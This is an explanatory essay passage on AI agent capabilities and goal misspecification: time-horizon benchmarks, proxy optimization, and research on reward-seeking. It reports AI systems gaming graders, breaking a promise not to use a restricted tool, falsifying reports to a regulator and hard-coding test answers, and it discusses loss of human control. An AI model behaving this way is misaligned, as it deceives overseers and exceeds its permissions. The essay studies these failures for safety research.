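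That growth has been fast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the second figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three estimates, none of which it considered robust: 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 with those runs excluded and over 270 with cheating counted as success.

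In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment.

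These measurements show capability growing faster than difficulty on tasks of a fixed length, whereas Simon argued that harder problems might cancel out gains in computing power. A project that takes a person a year doesn't get longer as models improve. Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubles every four months, while Cotra puts the average doubling time from 2019 through 2025 at a little over six months. If the horizon is now 12 hours and either rate continues, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in roughly two and a half to four years.

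The extrapolation may not hold, because difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

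### Coding inside AI companies

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the answers. Agents do worse on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

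*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's measurements. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The gap partly reflects the methods used. The 26.7 hours come from a general index of capabilities rather than a direct test. Tasks that nobody could complete also make an 80% standard much harder to meet. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a difference of more than a hundredfold suggests that clean test tasks are a poor guide to how reliably agents do everyday work.

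Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still decided what the code should do. A person may steer an agent by explaining a requirement that wasn't in the instructions, so steering doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake.

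Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a similar division of labor at OpenAI. Between January and August 2026, researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks, mostly in building software and running experiments, but rarely used them for high-level planning. People therefore still set most top-level subgoals, although this may partly reflect habit or caution.

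### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

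That is a roughly sixteenfold rise in 13 months, though the best agent still falls short on almost six projects in ten. We can't tell why from the score. Suppose a client orders a 30-second animated advertisement in the company's colors. The agent might lose a requirement, such as the colors, halfway through. It might make parts that don't match, such as 30 seconds of pictures and 34 seconds of sound. Or it might follow every instruction and still produce a dull advertisement. Better summaries could fix the first problem, and checking the assembled video could fix the second, but neither would make the advertisement more interesting.

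Earlier research suggests that teams of language models often fail because they coordinate poorly. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who sorted such teams' failures into flaws in system design, misalignment between agents and gaps in checking the result. Any of these can cause lost requirements, but mismatched parts come mainly from the last two.

Results also depend on the standard used. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the institute's standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2, which had matched or beaten a professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects.

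### Who notices the problem?

Some failures can't be traced to any one part of a job. Srinivasan and colleagues gave a task with conflicting requirements to their nine-agent team and to a single agent running on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500 and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

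Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else costs $1,445 per patient, while a budget of $1,000 per patient covers treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

Teams tended to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So more capable models don't reliably make safer teams, and a model with a small gap on one task may have a large gap on another.

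Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. An agent that writes one module may never run the whole program, so it doesn't find out that patients are going untreated. If it does find out, it may decide the problem is outside its assignment. Staying within an assignment is often sensible, but here it left nobody responsible for the whole result.

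To test this explanation, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. This is fairly good evidence, though the model that labeled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which might have influenced what it looked for, even though it had to quote the transcript for every behavior it recorded. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

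The researchers tried several remedies that did not reliably help: setting up a group chat, having agents review each other's work, telling the reviewers to focus on safety, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised scores by 26 points, mostly because agents tested the whole program and fixed the problems they found.

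A written safety specification from the project manager added 15 points on average, but had almost no effect on how often agents tested or noticed harm. It seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. Using both a lead and a specification added 32 points and was the most reliable remedy, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. In another test, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics scores above those of a single agent.

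Dietterich's robot, which left a room by the nearest door and ended up with a longer journey, also lacked information about the whole trip. The safety specification gives every coder this kind of information about the project, and the safety lead is responsible for the project as a whole. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks they chose because the goals conflict. Teams may do better on projects where saving money doesn't lead to deaths.

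### Exact checks, human judges and the best possible result

The table compares recent results by how people or programs checked them.

| Work | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Lean verifies every step | Solved |
| Freelance projects | Evaluators compare them with a professional's work | 41.3% at least as good |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | Standard for employees | None of six models met it |
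| Designing new AI evaluations | METR's researchers score them | None useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Comparison with human performance | Below human level |

Agents seem to do better where an exact check exists. With one, an agent can retry until its work passes, and mistakes in one part don't spread to the next. Exact checks also help in training, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Newsroom America notes that such training has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

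The comparison is imperfect because these tasks also differ in difficulty and in how many agents worked on them. An exact check isn't always enough. OpenAI's agents failed at most of the complex inference code tasks, even though programmers can run and test such code. Unlike Lean's check, which covers the whole proof, tests of a program cover only the cases somebody thought of.

These results are strong evidence that dividing up the work lets agents complete projects they could not plan action by action. They are much weaker evidence of near-maximizing, because most of them come from comparing agents with people or a pass mark rather than with the best possible result. The Navier–Stokes proof is a partial exception, because a valid proof settles the question and no other answer could be more correct. But OpenAI began with all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to only one.

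For freelance work, even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an agent was close to optimal, because it could get that score by matching the professional every time. For some other problems, it is possible to prove a limit on how good a result can be. If an algorithm finds a delivery route of 103 km and proves that no route is shorter than 100 km, its route is at most 3% longer than the shortest. Nobody can prove a similar limit for an advertisement or a research program.

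## Simplified goals: what strong planning does to whatever the goal omits

A coding agent can pass every test and still write a faulty program, because the tests don't check everything the program should do. Most goals that people give to machines or to each other are also incomplete. What people want is usually too complicated to write down or measure, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable goal that stands in for it. A school that wants educated pupils tracks exam results, and a video site that wants satisfied viewers tracks hours watched. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) describes proxies as tractable indicators that simplify complex objectives. A proxy is therefore also an abstraction, but of a goal rather than of the world.

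Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop being a good measure of a goal when someone optimizes hard for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them to control the economy. For example, exam results stop being a good guide to what pupils know when a school spends the whole year on past papers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the law to the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer can't fully observe what a worker does. If a hotel pays its cleaners by the room, they will clean more rooms but may stop dusting under the beds.

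### Errors about the world and errors about the goal

Suppose a delivery robot's map leaves out a locked gate. The robot plans a route through the gate, gets stuck and delivers nothing. The failure lowers the robot's score, so the robot or its engineers can find and correct the mistake.

Now suppose the map is perfect, but the robot's reward is the number of parcels it delivers per hour, regardless of their condition. The robot learns to throw parcels over fences. This raises its score, so its records show no problem, and a better planner would help it throw more.

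Errors in an agent's abstraction of the world tend to make its plans fail, but if the errors are in its abstraction of the goal, the plans can work and still achieve the wrong thing. The Doom agent acted as if fireballs would disappear, which was an error about the world, so it scored badly in the real game.

An omission in the reward can lead to an omission in the world model. Under the value equivalence principle, if the robot's reward ignores the condition of parcels, its world model can ignore it too without lowering its score. A robot with such a model won't predict that throwing a box will break the vase inside.

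An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals produced the same behavior during training. If the coin is elsewhere, an agent like this may get past every obstacle and still miss it.

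### When everything draws on the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the robot's goal mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each feature;
- all the features draw on limited resources, so when nothing is left over, raising one means lowering another;
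- each feature has a floor, the lowest level it can reach;
- the goal stays fixed, and the robot eventually gets the best possible score or comes as close to it as anyone likes.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature the goal leaves out will be at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes, so it would not have settled there.

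Suppose a nurse splits a 10-hour shift between medical procedures (a hours) and talking with patients (b hours). The true value of the shift is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. A scheduling program's goal includes only √a.

| Hours of procedures | Hours of talking | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 4.44 |
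| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the nurse starts with one hour of procedures, the proxy and the true value both rise until the split is even. After that, the true value falls, slowly at first and then quickly. When the program moves the last six minutes from talking to procedures, the proxy rises by less than 0.02 and the true value falls by 0.30.

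Near-maximizing can therefore be much less harmful than maximizing. A program that reaches 95% of the highest possible proxy score leaves a true value of 3.99 and does a little over a third of the damage that maximizing does. At 99%, the true value is 3.58. These figures depend on how the value of each extra hour of talking declines. If every hour were worth the same, at a rate that kept the even split best, the program at 95% would do about 69% of the damage.

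The loss in this example can't exceed 1.31, because the nurse can't spend less than zero hours talking. The second theorem covers features that can fall much further. For any level of true value, full optimization will end below it if the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough. For example, a program that ignores someone's bank balance could leave them in ruinous debt if the account has an unlimited overdraft, whereas without an overdraft it could at most empty the account.

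The second theorem also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, this holds if each feature's benefit relative to its cost shrinks toward zero as the feature grows.

They illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each feature at 5. If the site optimizes only revenue and quality until the other two reach zero, the total is about 14.1. In the simulations, optimizing any two of the four helped the designers at first but eventually left them worse off than at the start.

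The model's assumptions don't always hold, because some features that a goal leaves out also help to achieve it. For example, rested drivers have fewer accidents, so a company that counts only deliveries still has a reason to let its drivers sleep. The model excludes such cases by assuming that increasing any omitted feature, from any level, makes the goal harder to achieve. But even in these cases, the company's goal protects drivers' sleep only as long as more sleep means more deliveries.

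Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted feature exactly as it was, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, because nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. In the second, the person keeps changing the goal to cover the features that matter most at the moment. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can respond, or stop the person from changing the goal. Abstraction could make the second remedy harder to apply, since an agent that plans quickly may also act too quickly for the person to keep up.

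### Would the agent stop at "good enough"?

The nurse's schedule also illustrates the main objection to the idea that abstraction turns limited agents into dangerous maximizers. A satisficing program that stops once the proxy reaches 2.5 produces a schedule with a true value of 4.44, which is 99% of the best possible. Abstraction might let it find that schedule in a second instead of an hour, but faster planning doesn't affect whether the program stops at 2.5.

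Satisficing limits the damage here only if the program avoids going far beyond the standard. A schedule with ten hours of procedures also meets the standard of a proxy score of at least 2.5. The true value averages about 4.1 if the program picks at random among all the schedules that meet the standard, but it is 3.16 if the first acceptable schedule the program finds is the most extreme one.

One answer to the objection is that training rewards higher scores. GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. Suppose four attempts score 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7. The average is 2.55, so training makes the attempt that stopped at 2.5 less likely. As the model improves, the average rises too, so any score can eventually fall below it.

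But the pressure depends on how the designers define the reward. If every score of 2.5 or more counts as a pass, the last three attempts get the same reward, and training doesn't favor 2.7 over 2.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, reports that reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among attempts and levels off as the spread disappears. With one constant fitted to a single training run, this rule predicted the gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A pass mark still pushes a model to pass as often as possible, perhaps by cheating, but doesn't push it to exceed the standard.

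Another answer is that success at one subgoal frees effort for the next. Suppose the nurse's time starts split evenly between talking and procedures, and the program gets a series of small tasks, each of which moves 1.25 hours from talking to procedures. After four tasks, no time is left for talking. The program met a modest standard every time but ended up with the same schedule as a maximizer. Abstraction speeds this up because a program that finishes one task early can start the next. People also tend to raise their standards when results come easily, as a house seller might after getting many early offers. A limit on the total hours of procedures would prevent the problem, but someone would have to know it was needed.

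Both answers show how an agent that could stop early might still push too far, but not that it must, because designers can cap the reward for each task and limit the total effect of many tasks.

### Which simplified goals training favors

If training favors higher scores, a model could learn to pursue the score itself. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behavior on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

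Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an AI-controlled boat that reward hacked by going around in circles. The boat had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't reward-seeking. A model can also be reward-seeking while behaving as its designers intended. For example, it might consider cheating on a coding test, but solve the problem properly because it decides that the grader would notice.

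Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

To see why variety might matter, suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the model gets plenty of practice at the tricks that work there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, it gets only 100 attempts to learn the tricks that work in each. But a habit of working out what the grader rewards may carry over between environments, in which case all 10,000 attempts strengthen it. Similarly, the delivery robot's ready-made routes were worth preparing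 only because it could reuse them for many goals.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea in an earlier toy model. If p is the probability that the model reasons about reward in an environment, its expected score there is

p × S + (1 − p) × L,

where S is its average score when it reasons about reward and L is its average score when it relies on local tricks. Training raises p when S is higher than L, but it also improves S and L themselves. If reward-seeking transfers well between environments and local tricks don't, adding environments eventually lets reward-seeking win. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

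These results depend on the toy model's assumptions about transfer. The toy model also sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that a model could in principle memorize good actions for every environment without thinking about reward. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic probably also carries over between environments, so varied training should favor harmless general skills too.

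How fast a trait spreads also depends on how common it already is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a simple case, the trait's growth at each step is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where p is now the share of attempts that show the trait. Suppose attempts with the trait earn 0.3 more on average. The product is 0.027 when 10% of attempts show it and 0.075 when half do. If no attempts show it, the product is zero and the trait can't spread.

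Training can change how common a trait is even if the trait earns no reward. In a toy experiment from the same study, the reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, not on an added trait. The trait still became more frequent during training when it was more common among good actions, and less frequent when it was more common among bad ones.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests another reason to expect reward-seeking, which is that the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning. A model with a different goal would first have to work out that scoring well in training serves that goal.

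### The o3 experiments

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They tested versions saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the designers want. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on fictional documents with opposite claims. For example, the first copy learned that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and that OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops, while the second learned the reverse. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points.

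They could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but a model might not treat them as true there, or might detect a test and choose whatever it predicts the researchers want to see. Documents about list comprehensions might also make a model use them more just by mentioning them. Using two copies guards against this simpler explanation, because the documents for both copies discuss the same two styles.

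Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often, on average, when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. When two of those other authorities conflicted with each other in the documents, the model's preferences changed comparatively little over training.

The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

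| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty was rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the late version look like an improvement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports a similar pattern on a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

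To check their method, the researchers applied it to models with known tendencies. When they trained models to please one authority, the largest gap usually favored that authority. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training changed another model, Kimi K2.5, much less.

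This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The experiment can't confirm that varied training caused the increase, since the researchers compared stages of a single run instead of runs with more and less varied training. Other models may develop differently. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

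Reward-seeking is also easier to change if designers can predict which rewards encourage it. The Beam report found that its equations correctly predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehavior. But a reward-seeking model may respond to a correction by learning what its grader penalizes, and behave differently where it expects no grader.

### Do leaks limit the damage?

The optimistic reading is that an agent with a bad goal has to plan with the same leaky abstractions as any other agent. Sutton and Javed restate the big world hypothesis in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. If the hypothesis is right, a misaligned agent's long plans will often go wrong, and people may have time to notice and stop it. Heninger and Johnson's argument about chaos also supports this reading, since even a superintelligence could not predict some of the things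 it wanted to control.

The pessimistic reading is that an agent can be generally competent but careless about whatever its goal leaves out. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or playing down problems. It describes this misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a consistent motive to score well. It also discusses how such motives could lead to humans losing control, though it calls this analysis speculative.

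Experiments also suggest that greater ability can make a flawed goal more harmful. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often got higher proxy scores and lower true scores than less capable ones. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, one of which involved a proxy measure. Language models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

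Leaks protect what people value only if they keep the agent from using it up. Suppose the scheduling program still assigns all ten hours to procedures but plans so poorly that it wastes two of them. The true value is √8, or 2.83, which is less than the 3.16 a competent maximizer would produce. If its mistakes instead keep it from taking the last 3.75 hours away from talking, the true value is 4.44.

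The optimistic reading is therefore more convincing for plans that people would resist. To take control of a well-defended computer network, an agent has to predict what the defenders will do, and they can look for flaws in its strategy as a poker opponent would. Careless damage requires much less knowledge, since a robot can break a vase without having an accurate model of it.

An agent that keeps learning also has a reason to fix any mistake about the world that lowers its score, but it has no such reason to fix an omission in its goal. The delivery robot will find out about the locked gate on its first trip, but it could throw thousands of parcels over fences without learning that people object.
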